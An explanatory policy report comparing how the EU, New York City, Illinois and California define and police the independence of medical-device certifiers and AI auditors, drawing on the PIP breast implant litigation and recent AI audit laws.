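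European rules make it harder to shop around than it was for Israeli bond issuers. A medical device manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or another body refused. But it can still apply first to the notified body with the most lenient reputation.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants worldwide for almost two decades. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, began approving PIP's quality system in 1997. In 2010, inspectors from the French medicines regulator found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone not cleared for human use. The company closed, and a French court later convicted its founder of fraud.

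TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial gel. However, the company's purchase records could have exposed the fraud. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that appeal judges in Aix-en-Provence found an "obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. For example, if each implant needs 300 grams of gel, three tonnes is enough for 10,000 implants, so a factory that bought that much and made 50,000 is getting gel from somewhere else.

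The litigation over TÜV Rheinland's certification of PIP breast implants lasted more than a decade. A court in Toulon held the company liable in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. The 2015 ruling would have forced some 1,700 women to repay compensation, but the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, overturned it in October 2018 and ordered a retrial (Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018)). In May 2021 the Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent in certifying the implants, according to AP's *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court* (2021).

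A second case, over faulty breast implants, involved 20,000 victims in 14 countries. Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants* reports that the Toulon court awarded each plaintiff €3,000. In February 2021 the court in Aix ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay that amount to more than 13,000 women. Two years later it assessed 13 victims individually and awarded them an average of €16,555, with the highest award above €37,000 (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023).

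The latest known rulings are from the Court of Cassation in January and June 2024. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, the court held that a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect. The EU's Court of Justice had taken a narrower view in 2017. It held that the rules then in force did not generally require certifiers to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but that a certifier with evidence of a problem had to act on it.

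The PIP case shows that coming from another country is not enough to make a certifier effective. The French regulator caught the fraud after reports that an unusual number of implants were rupturing, and it could send in inspectors whom PIP had not hired. The case is not evidence about self-review, because no court appears to have found that TÜV Rheinland advised PIP or had personal ties to its managers. TÜV Rheinland depended on PIP for its fee, as every notified body depends on its clients, but the rulings criticise its lack of care without finding that it was lenient towards a customer.

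### Fewer certifiers after the 2017 regulation

The EU responded with Regulation 2017/745, which required every medical device certifier to reapply for designation. Experts from the Commission and other member states now join the national authority in assessing each applicant. Certifiers must make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years. They may not advise a manufacturer, its suppliers or its competitors on the design, construction, marketing or maintenance of the devices they assess. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

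Europe had roughly 80 notified bodies for medical devices when the PIP breast implant scandal broke. Stricter checks had reduced the number to fewer than 60 by the time the EU Medical Device Regulation passed. Only about 20 had been designated under the regulation when it took effect on 26 May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. By January 2023, 36 had been designated.

Meanwhile, existing certificates were running out. When the Commission proposed more time in January 2023, it counted 22,793 certificates issued under the old rules, of which 17,095 would expire between January and May 2024. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules and received 1,990 certificates. The notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 certificates by May 2024, fewer than a third of those they would need to replace. Manufacturers surveyed by their trade association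 in 2022 reported an average wait of 13 to 18 months.

In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To qualify, manufacturers had to apply for a new certificate by 26 May 2024 and sign a contract with a notified body by 26 September. About 50 bodies had the new designation by 2025, so supply recovered, but it took several years.

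The shortage had more to do with the regulation's other demands than with its independence rules. The regulation required more clinical evidence and more expert staff, and it made thousands of manufacturers renew their certificates at about the same time. A ban on consulting costs a certifier some income, but a requirement to employ specialists in heart valves can stop it from operating. For a country planning AI audits, timing matters most. If the duty to have an audit begins before enough assessors are approved, the government will probably have to relax the standards for assessors or postpone the duty, as the EU did.

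### How small states manage without their own certifiers

A member state does not need a notified body of its own. Its manufacturers can hire one abroad, and its hospitals can buy any device with a valid certificate. The state still needs an authority that can investigate complaints and take dangerous products off the market, but this work takes fewer specialists than certifying every product.

EU law also lets a state use another member state's accreditation body, the organisation that checks certifiers. Regulation 765/2008 allows each member state only one such body. If a state decides that having one, or offering a particular type of accreditation, is not economically worthwhile, it must as far as possible use another member state's. A certifier can also apply abroad if its national body does not accredit its type of work, or has not passed an evaluation by its foreign counterparts for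 that work. A country of half a million people could therefore have a local AI assessor without employing anyone qualified to judge the assessor's competence.

Accreditation bodies are non-profit and may not compete with one another, unlike the certifiers they oversee, which compete for clients. A certifier cannot normally avoid a strict accreditation body by applying to a more lenient one in a neighbouring country.

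A small state may even host a certifier that works mainly for foreign clients. HTCert is based in Cyprus, which has only about a million people, but it can sell its services throughout the EU. Its potential market is far larger than the one Malta's systems auditors had, so it need not depend on a few local companies. The Cypriot authorities still have to supervise it, so the problem of a small regulator overseeing a specialised firm remains.

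The number of certifiers can overstate a manufacturer's options because some belong to the same group. Team-NB lists three Kiwa companies, in the Netherlands, Italy and Turkey, and two each for DEKRA, DNV and Eurofins. If a manufacturer has a tie that disqualifies one company in a group, another in that group may not be much of an alternative.

Countries outside the EU can also use foreign certifiers, but they have less control over the arrangement. Switzerland accepts EU certificates for medical devices, but the EU has not recognised certificates from Swiss certifiers since 2021. British notified bodies lost their EU status after Brexit, and BSI, the British standards organisation, now certifies devices for the EU from the Netherlands. Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein normally join the EU's system through the European Economic Area agreement. As of June 2026, the AI Act was still under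 scrutiny for inclusion in that agreement, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit.

### Which AI systems need a certifier

The AI Act places its main duties on the provider, which develops a system, or has one developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. Providers of "high-risk" systems must show that they meet the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and in most cases they can do this themselves. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and notified bodies have a role in only one of them, biometrics, which includes face recognition and software that infers people's emotions. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedures from the perspective of staff at Germany's accreditation body.

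| System | Who assesses it before it goes on the market or into use |
|---|---|
| A bank's model for scoring loan applicants | The provider |
| A tool for screening job applicants | The provider |
| Biometric identification for private use | A notified body, or the provider if it fully applies the official standards |
| Face recognition for the police | The public authority that supervises such systems |
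| Triage software that is a medical device needing a certifier | A medical device notified body |

The EU considers credit scoring risky enough to regulate closely, but it doesn't require an independent check of a model before a bank uses it to decide on loans. A bank that builds its own model is both provider and deployer, so it assesses its own work. Public authorities can still investigate later.

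The Act also does little for a country that wants audits of deployers. A notified body examines the provider's system and quality controls, but it does not visit each hospital that buys triage software to check whether nurses can overrule it.

Whether biometric providers can assess themselves depends on "harmonised standards", technical standards that the EU accepts as a way of meeting the Act's requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, records that only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had been published. Once the rules apply, biometric providers will generally need a notified body until more standards appear.

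Police systems are a particular problem for small states. Zenner (2024), listing member states' duties under the Act, notes that the market surveillance authority must be able to act as the notified body for biometric systems used by police, immigration or asylum authorities. The authority therefore needs its own people who can assess face recognition, because the state cannot simply send the police's supplier to a private certifier in the Netherlands. The authority must then supervise the system it approved, which creates a self-review threat inside the government.

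### Later dates for the AI rules

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It cites delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities.

National governments were slow to set up the authorities that designate certifiers. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, and Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* also reports that some states were late in appointing the authorities. In October 2025, Team-NB warned that a shortage of certifiers could "massively hinder" the AI Act (Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*). Its members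 sell certification, so they had an interest in faster designation, but they had also just been through the medical device shortage.

The 2026 regulation is meant to avoid a repeat by using existing certifiers. A notified body for medical devices may assess the AI in those devices if its existing designation included a check of its independence and AI competence. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for such products begin. Certifiers can submit one application for designation under both the AI Act and the product law where the product law allows it.

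Few organisations have publicly reported progress towards certifying biometric AI. DEKRA (2026) announced on 10 March that it was the first to receive accreditation for this work, and BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation two weeks later. The Dutch accreditation council granted both. Accreditation comes before designation, and neither company said it had been designated. No member state is known to have designated a body under the AI Act. Readers can check the current count in the list of designated bodies, which the Commission must publish according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 35*.

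### The AI Act's independence conditions

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessment staff may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or represent those who are. They may still use an assessed system that they need for their own operations.

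Notified bodies also may not do anything that could conflict with their independence of judgement in the work for which they are designated. Under the article, this applies "in particular" to consultancy. The article sets no time limit, so it is unclear whether a firm that stopped advising a face recognition company last year may certify its product today. Malta's 2018 draft, with its 12-month bar, was clearer on this point.

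In other ways the EU's conditions are much stricter than Malta's. Malta allowed an auditor to advise one company and audit another. An EU notified body for biometric AI that advises one provider would have trouble showing its independence when assessing a competitor. The ban on developing high-risk systems could also exclude many firms that now offer AI assurance, since a large share of those in the British market also develop AI.

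Services that fall between advice and assessment are harder to classify. BSI, for example, also sells tests of algorithms and datasets. Telling a provider that its system fails to recognise 8% of older women is only a measurement, but a tester that also recommends different training data is giving advice. If it later certified the system, it would partly be judging its own advice. BSI has not said that it gives such advice to companies it certifies, but a regulator would need to know how a certifier separates testing from advice.

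The Act is less strict about certifiers helping to write standards. Article 31 requires certifiers either to take part in European standards organisations, to be represented there, or to keep up to date with the relevant standards. A certifier can therefore help draft a standard and later assess products against it. Many companies and national delegations share the drafting, but if a country has only one AI certifier, that firm may also be the country's only expert on the standards committee.

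Certifiers also need liability insurance and permanent access to staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI. A firm of six people could satisfy every rule on conflicts of interest and still not meet these requirements.

### Two years between consulting and certifying

International standards partly fill the gap on time limits. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for organisations that certify management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to run part of its business. The 2015 edition prohibits a certifier from offering management system consultancy. The ban covers the certifier's whole legal entity and any company it controls, and applies even to clients the certifier will never certify.

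The standard then deals with less direct ties, for which it recognises a gap of at least two years as a suitable safeguard:

- If a related organisation, such as a sister company, has advised a client on its management system, the certifier should wait two years after the advice ends before certifying that system.
- If an employee personally advised the client, the employee should stay out of its certification for two years.
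- If the certifier carried out the client's internal audits, it should wait two years after the last one.

Consultancy here means helping to set up, run or maintain the management system. A certifier can teach a public course on the standard if it does not offer solutions specific to a client. Building a bank's loan model is not consultancy in this sense, so the certifier would have to consider it under the standard's general duty to deal with threats to impartiality.

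ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, so that standard's ban on consulting and its two-year gaps also apply to these certifiers. In a small market, this would force each firm to choose between consulting on AI management systems and certifying them. The gap for related organisations is twice as long as Malta's, but an adviser's design can still be in use after either gap ends.

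Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* points out that ISO/IEC 42006 does not cover assurance of individual AI systems. A bank with one of these certificates has procedures for managing its AI, perhaps including a procedure for testing loan models, but the certificate does not show whether a particular loan model treats men and women alike.

For notified bodies under the AI Act, the more important standard is ISO/IEC 17065, on certifying products. Jacobs and colleagues report that Europe's accreditation bodies prefer it for the Act's certification procedure. The standard bars certifiers from consulting for their clients, but it has no fixed waiting period for staff who have advised on a product. The certifier or the certification scheme sets the period, which is commonly two years, according to a note in the 2012 edition. A government that wants certainty would have to write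 the period into its own rules.

### What a borrowed assessor can and cannot do

A foreign assessor is less likely to have advised the deployer, employed its managers or helped the government draft the rules. It also loses less if it offends a local bank, because most of its clients are elsewhere. These advantages are substantial in a country where everyone in the field knows everyone else.

Foreign certifiers still face the pressure that comes from being paid by the client. They want the client to renew, and a client with access to dozens of certifiers can more easily find a lenient one, as with New York's garages. The country benefits more from using a foreign assessor if its regulator picks the assessor.

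Language can make a foreign assessor less effective. Nurses who write their triage notes in Icelandic may use abbreviations that no automatic translator can interpret. Staff may also be less frank when they speak through an interpreter supplied by the hospital. Language affects numerical tests less. If a bank decided 40,000 loan applications last year and gives the assessor a file of 31,000, the assessor can ask about the other 9,000 without any local knowledge. TÜV Rheinland should have asked the same kind of question about PIP's gel.

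Local help can make a foreign assessor much more effective, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a local assessor with ties to the hospital has a 70% chance of finding a fault and a 70% chance of reporting it if found, or 49% overall. A foreign assessor has only a 50% chance of finding the fault but a 95% chance of reporting it if found, or 47.5% overall. If an interpreter and a local nurse raise the foreign assessor's chance of finding the fault to 65%, the overall figure rises to about 62%. These helpers must also have no ties to the hospital, but an unconnected nurse is easier to find than an unconnected audit firm.

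Foreign assessors' unfamiliarity with local law is a smaller problem within the EU, because certifiers there all assess products against the same AI Act. A country that writes its own AI rules loses much of this advantage. A foreign firm may not know that local law protects a group that its standard fairness test does not cover, or that a court has ruled on what banks must tell applicants they refuse. The country could make the work easier for foreign firms by adopting an international standard and adding a short list of local requirements.

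The regulator's lack of control over a foreign assessor is harder to fix. Under the AI Act, authorities can restrict a system used in their country or take it off the market, but normally only the state that designated the assessor can withdraw that designation. If that state does nothing, the others can complain to the Commission, which can step in. New Zealand similarly relies mainly on Australia to oversee Australian auditors. The regulator may also find a foreign assessor's certificates hard to read, because the Act requires them to be in a language that authorities in the assessor's country understand.

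Foreign certification can also leave victims far from the courts that hear their claims. The Irish Times' *French court orders damages for thousands of victims of faulty breast implants* reports that up to 10,000 Irish women were affected. They had relied on a German certifier's approval of a French factory, and the main claims against that certifier went through the French courts. The lawyer for the 2,700 women in the Paris case said they had waited ten years. PIP's insurance covered only harm in France, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the EU's ban on discrimination by nationality did not prohibit this restriction.

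A small country can address some of these problems by requiring a foreign assessor, before starting work, to carry insurance for people harmed there, appoint a local agent who can receive legal claims, and promise to give the regulator its working papers. Malta's register already required foreign auditors to appoint an agent. An assessor may decide that meeting these conditions is not worthwhile for one small client, especially when demand is high in its home market. During the medical device shortage, certifiers had more applicants than they could handle, and a hospital system in a country of half a million people would not have been an obvious priority. Several small countries could attract more interest from assessors by agreeing on the same conditions and hiring them together.

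## How American laws define an independent AI auditor

The EU lets manufacturers choose their certifier, but only from a list of government-designated bodies. American laws on AI audits mostly work without such a list. They require an organisation to hire an independent auditor, or set rules for auditors, and largely leave the organisation and the auditor to decide whether the auditor is independent. New York City took this approach in its 2021 law on hiring software. Illinois and California passed broader laws in 2026, and six AI companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors by the end of that year.

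### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 24/30, or 0.8. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a low one, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

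The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined the auditor in rules it issued in 2023. An independent auditor is a person or group capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. Three kinds of tie disqualify an auditor:

- it is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool
- it has an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor at any point during the audit
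- it has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either of them at any point during the audit.

The rule against self-review is strong because it has no time limit. A firm that helped build a tool in 2019 still may not audit it in 2026. The rules on jobs and money are much weaker because they apply only during the audit. An auditor could start work for the vendor days after signing its report. The definition also does not require auditors to show any skill, and the city keeps no register of auditors.

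For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law, including auditors. The interviewees disagreed widely about what makes an auditor legitimate, and people calling themselves auditors played four different roles. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem was, but they are good evidence that the definition did not settle who counted as independent, because people whose business depended on the answer still disagreed.

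Enforcement of the law was also weak. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

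These findings are about employers and do not show that any auditor was biased. They do show that a regulator that waits for complaints can miss problems. A rejected applicant rarely knows that software screened her application, and is even less likely to know whether the auditor used to work for the vendor.

### What Illinois and California enacted

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law as Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, after it passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

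The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its requirement to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law lists the topics the plan must cover, but the developer writes it and defines the thresholds at which a risk becomes serious. The developer therefore supplies some of the criteria for its own audit, as applicants did in Malta's certification scheme. An auditor could correctly report that a developer had followed its plan even if the plan was weak.

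Governor Gavin Newsom signed two complementary California laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and sets rules for registered auditors. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a higher tier of "independent verification organisations", which the state will designate for their expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028.

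Neither California law requires an audit, and SB 813 says so expressly. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that several bills had proposed compulsory AI audits but none with that requirement had become law. Two bills still under discussion at the time would have required annual audits of companion chatbots.

Like Malta, California is therefore regulating auditors before it has created much demand for them. It has advantages that Malta lacked, including a very large economy and many AI companies. The registry will also cover voluntary audits. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, and that term includes any audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft would have covered only audits that a statute required.

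### Who may audit

Illinois requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Allowing contractors helps a small profession, because an accounting firm with no AI scientists of its own could qualify by hiring some for the job. But the developer judges a firm's competence when it picks one, and the state can dispute that judgement only afterwards.

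The law firm Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it advises developers to start looking well before 2028, because traditional financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. It suggests that firms from neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity auditing could learn the work in time. Bramwell's newspaper column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) exaggerates when it calls the auditors that the law requires "a profession that does not exist", since some firms already sell AI assurance. But nobody in the United States has experience of auditing a frontier developer under a state law, because no state required it before.

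California's registry has a low barrier to entry. An applicant gives its contact details, the state laws it audits against, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words, and a written procedure that identifies the standards it uses. It must also explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The law makes each auditor responsible for assigning a team that "collectively" has the necessary skills, so a statistician and a lawyer can each supply skills the other lacks. It does not require an exam or an interview, both of which Malta used. The state must warn readers on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

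Designation under SB 813 should mean more, because the state will examine each applicant's qualifications and proposed methods. But the agency has not yet published its criteria, so it is unclear how strict they will be. BSA, a software trade association, opposed the bill in August 2026, partly because it thought the bill did too little to ensure that designated organisations would be competent and credible.

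Industry groups used the shortage of auditors to argue against regulation from the start. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. These groups represent companies that would have to pay for audits, but their description of the shortage broadly matches Latham's.

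The campaign group Oakland Privacy drew the opposite conclusion, arguing in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) that people will move into a new market once one exists, and that the state should encourage them. Europe's experience with medical device certifiers offers some support for both sides. The supply of certifiers recovered after the EU tightened its rules, but only after it had postponed its deadlines by several years.

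### Which ties disqualify an auditor

Illinois bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has "a financial interest" in the other. This excludes both an auditor that owns shares in the developer and one that the developer has invested in. New York's rule mentions only the auditor's interest in the developer.

The Illinois definitions do not explain what a financial interest is. The phrase could be read broadly enough to cover an auditor whose pension fund holds a few of the developer's shares, because the law has no exception for small or indirect holdings. A narrower reading might not cover a firm that earns millions by advising the developer, because people do not usually describe a consulting contract as an interest in the client. The law also allows the developer to pay the auditor "for its services" without specifying that these must be audit services.

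The law also does not expressly ban self-review. A firm could design a developer's system for reporting safety incidents in 2027, then audit that system in 2028. The developer might still be breaking the law, since the audit must be "independent" and follow generally accepted auditing standards, and the accountants' code treats self-review as a serious threat to independence. But a court or the attorney general would have to infer that from the law's general wording.

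Illinois relies on disclosure for people with past ties to the developer. The audit report must name the personnel involved, list their conflicts of interest and describe how the firm manages them. This is practical where many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, because a ban on former employees would exclude much of the available expertise. Disclosure at least lets readers decide how far to trust the report, provided the developer does not redact the relevant lines before publication.

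California's AB 1405 has more detailed rules, starting with a general test. An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship "that would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. This resembles the accountants' test of independence in appearance. A reasonable audit fee alone does not count against the auditor.

The law also bars auditors from evaluating their own work, including any system, process, control or assessment that they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the auditee. Like New York's rule on self-review, the ban does not expire. The main uncertainty is what "materially" covers. A firm that wrote a bank's whole testing procedure is clearly excluded, but a firm that spent two hours commenting on a draft could argue that its contribution was too small to be material.

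The rules on employment changed most during the bill's passage. The earlier text, in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), prohibited an auditor from accepting a job with an auditee for 12 months after completing the audit, and from auditing an organization that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that these bars were meant to prevent collusion. An auditor who hopes for a well-paid job with the client has a reason to be lenient, and a one-year wait makes the job less attractive.

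The enacted law prohibits individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting employment with the auditee "while participating in the audit", but not afterward. It also keeps a narrower version of the look-back rule, under which a firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee in a role with material responsibility for, or material participation in, the subject of the audit. An engineer who ran a company's safety testing until March 2029 could not audit it until March 2030, while a payroll employee who left at the same time could do so immediately.

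The enacted law is stricter than the draft in some ways and weaker in another. The draft only stopped an auditor from accepting a job, so an auditor could discuss one during the audit and start 12 months later. The enacted law forbids that discussion. The draft also had no express rule against self-review. But under the enacted law, an auditor can finish the report, telephone the client the next day and start work there the following week. Both sides can expect this during the audit without discussing it.

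| Tie | New York City | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm designed what it now audits | Barred if it helped develop the tool | No express bar | Barred if its role was material |
| The firm owns shares in the auditee | Barred during the audit if the interest is direct or material | Barred | Depends on the general test |
| The auditee owns shares in the firm | No express bar | Barred | Depends on the general test |
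| A team member left the auditee six months ago | Barred if they worked on or used the tool | Disclosure of any conflict | Barred if they had a material role in what the firm is auditing |
| A team member joins the auditee a month after the audit | Allowed | No express bar | Allowed if talks began after the audit |

California's AB 1405 lets licensed accountants and accounting firms satisfy its independence rules by following their profession's own standards, including the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. This spares them from following two sets of rules on the same subject, and the accountants' rules are older and more detailed. But if an accounting firm and an engineering firm have the same tie to a client, the law might let one audit it and not the other.

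Both states also ask auditors to do something close to consulting. In California, the report must describe, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably fix each fault. In Illinois, it must include any recommendations the auditor has for improving compliance. If the company follows the advice and hires the same auditor the next year, the auditor will be reviewing its own recommendation. California's ban probably does not apply, because recommending a control is not the same as designing it. The international standards for certifiers are stricter and treat client-specific solutions as consultancy. An auditor can reduce the problem by describing what a fix must achieve and leaving the company to choose one.

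### Who chooses and pays

In New York, Illinois and California, the auditee or another company with an interest in the result normally picks and pays the auditor. None of the laws uses random assignment or a common fund, the two main features of the Gujarat trial.

Illinois forbids a developer to make whether or how much an auditor is paid depend on the audit's results. SB 813 has the same rule for designated organisations and adds that they may accept payment at "reasonable market rates". This standard could help prevent both inflated fees, which might be disguised rewards, and very low ones, which an audit firm might offer in the hope of selling advice later. It will be hard to apply at first, because a market with only a handful of audits has no established rate.

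Even if a law bans results-based pay, a developer that dislikes a critical report can hire a different auditor the next year, which puts pressure on the auditor to be lenient. A law could reduce this pressure by requiring the developer to appoint an auditor for several years and explain any early dismissal. Illinois requires only that the developer hire an auditor each year.

In June 2026 Anthropic, an AI developer that would have to undergo such audits, published a policy framework that would go further. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer and would generally be free to publish their concerns. Anthropic also suggested paying evaluators from government money or a pooled fund, so that they do not depend on any one developer. As quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the framework has the developer, not a public body, "engage"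 the evaluator. The developer would therefore still control the appointment, even if a pooled fund removed its control over the fee.

The value of a favourable report to a company also affects the pressure on its auditor, and California reduced that value. The 2025 versions of SB 813 would have given companies legal protection if a private body had certified their AI. At first, certification would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version replaced this with a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. Companies therefore gain less from a favourable report than they would have under the original plan, and have less reason to want a lenient auditor.

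### Who checks the auditor

Illinois requires more disclosure of the audit report than California does. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The lead auditor must sign the report, and it must explain the audit's methods. Latham & Watkins notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for a first violation is about 0.2% of that revenue.

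The law does not require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work, and one provision could make doing so difficult. To protect secrets and security, a developer may stop the auditor from taking notes, copying documents or removing material from the developer's offices. Such restrictions may be reasonable for a file that explains how to steal an AI model. But if the auditor leaves with no record of what it saw, another assessor cannot easily tell how many incident reports it examined.

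California requires registered auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. An auditor that examined the same controls under both states' laws would have to negotiate how to preserve the evidence, perhaps in a sealed archive on the developer's premises. The California report goes to the auditee, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The report must describe any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, which is useful to the company's board but not to outsiders who never see the report.

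California relies on complaints to find misconduct by auditors. Anyone can report it through the state's website, and the agency may then investigate. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving the auditor notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem, and it can refer the case to the attorney general. If the auditor is an accountant, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates.

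New York's experience suggests that complaints from the public will be rare. California is more likely to hear from insiders, because AB 1405 prohibits an auditor from silencing or punishing employees who report it. A junior analyst who sees her manager delete an unfavorable result knows far more about the audit than a rejected applicant does, but she may still keep quiet if her field has few other employers.

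SB 813 provides somewhat closer supervision of the designated organisations. Each must report annually on its methods and on any changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and consider conflicts of interest when it does so.

The supervised organisations can help shape these rules. The agency must consult auditors, verification organisations and AI companies as appropriate, and its working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including competitors makes it harder for one company to write a test around its own product, but does less to stop them from agreeing on a test they can all easily pass. The agency makes the final decision and must report the groups' findings to the legislature, which gives outsiders some chance to object.

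An earlier version of the bill would have given the work to a commission of seven members, including two from businesses that develop or deploy AI. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for every industry. The legislature dropped the commission, so the agency has to find that expertise through its working groups.

In June 2026, members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act", under which a federal centre would license verification organisations. The centre would also set their conflict-of-interest rules, receive their audit results and suspend those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed organisation twice a year. Developers would still choose their auditor, but a licensed auditor would have more to lose from a dishonest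 report than an unlicensed one. Illinois lets developers follow federal rules instead of its own if the state finds them equivalent, so a federal law like this could eventually replace the Illinois audit.

### The White House accord

The companies' first deadline comes much sooner. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House that committed them to outside assessment. In December they agreed to the dates listed in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

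Desai criticised the accord in November for leaving out who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells such audits, but she is right about these omissions, and the December deadlines do not fix them. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before work begins and to undergo independent quality review. She also warns that audits could become too expensive for smaller developers.

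The order of the deadlines creates a risk of self-review. Each company will hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, when it may want expert help writing them. If the auditor provides that help, it will later assess the company against standards it helped to write. California's law would probably prohibit this for a registered auditor, but the registry does not open until 2029. Illinois's law does not expressly prohibit it, and the audits it requires do not begin until 2028. For now, the companies can avoid the problem only by hiring one firm to advise and another to audit.

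### Standards from researchers and evaluators

People who work on evaluations have tried to supply some of the missing detail. In a January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues set a more demanding goal than the Illinois law does. They define such an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep, secure access to non-public information. An auditor under the Illinois law can report that a developer followed its own plan, but this kind of auditor would also test whether the developer's public statements are true.

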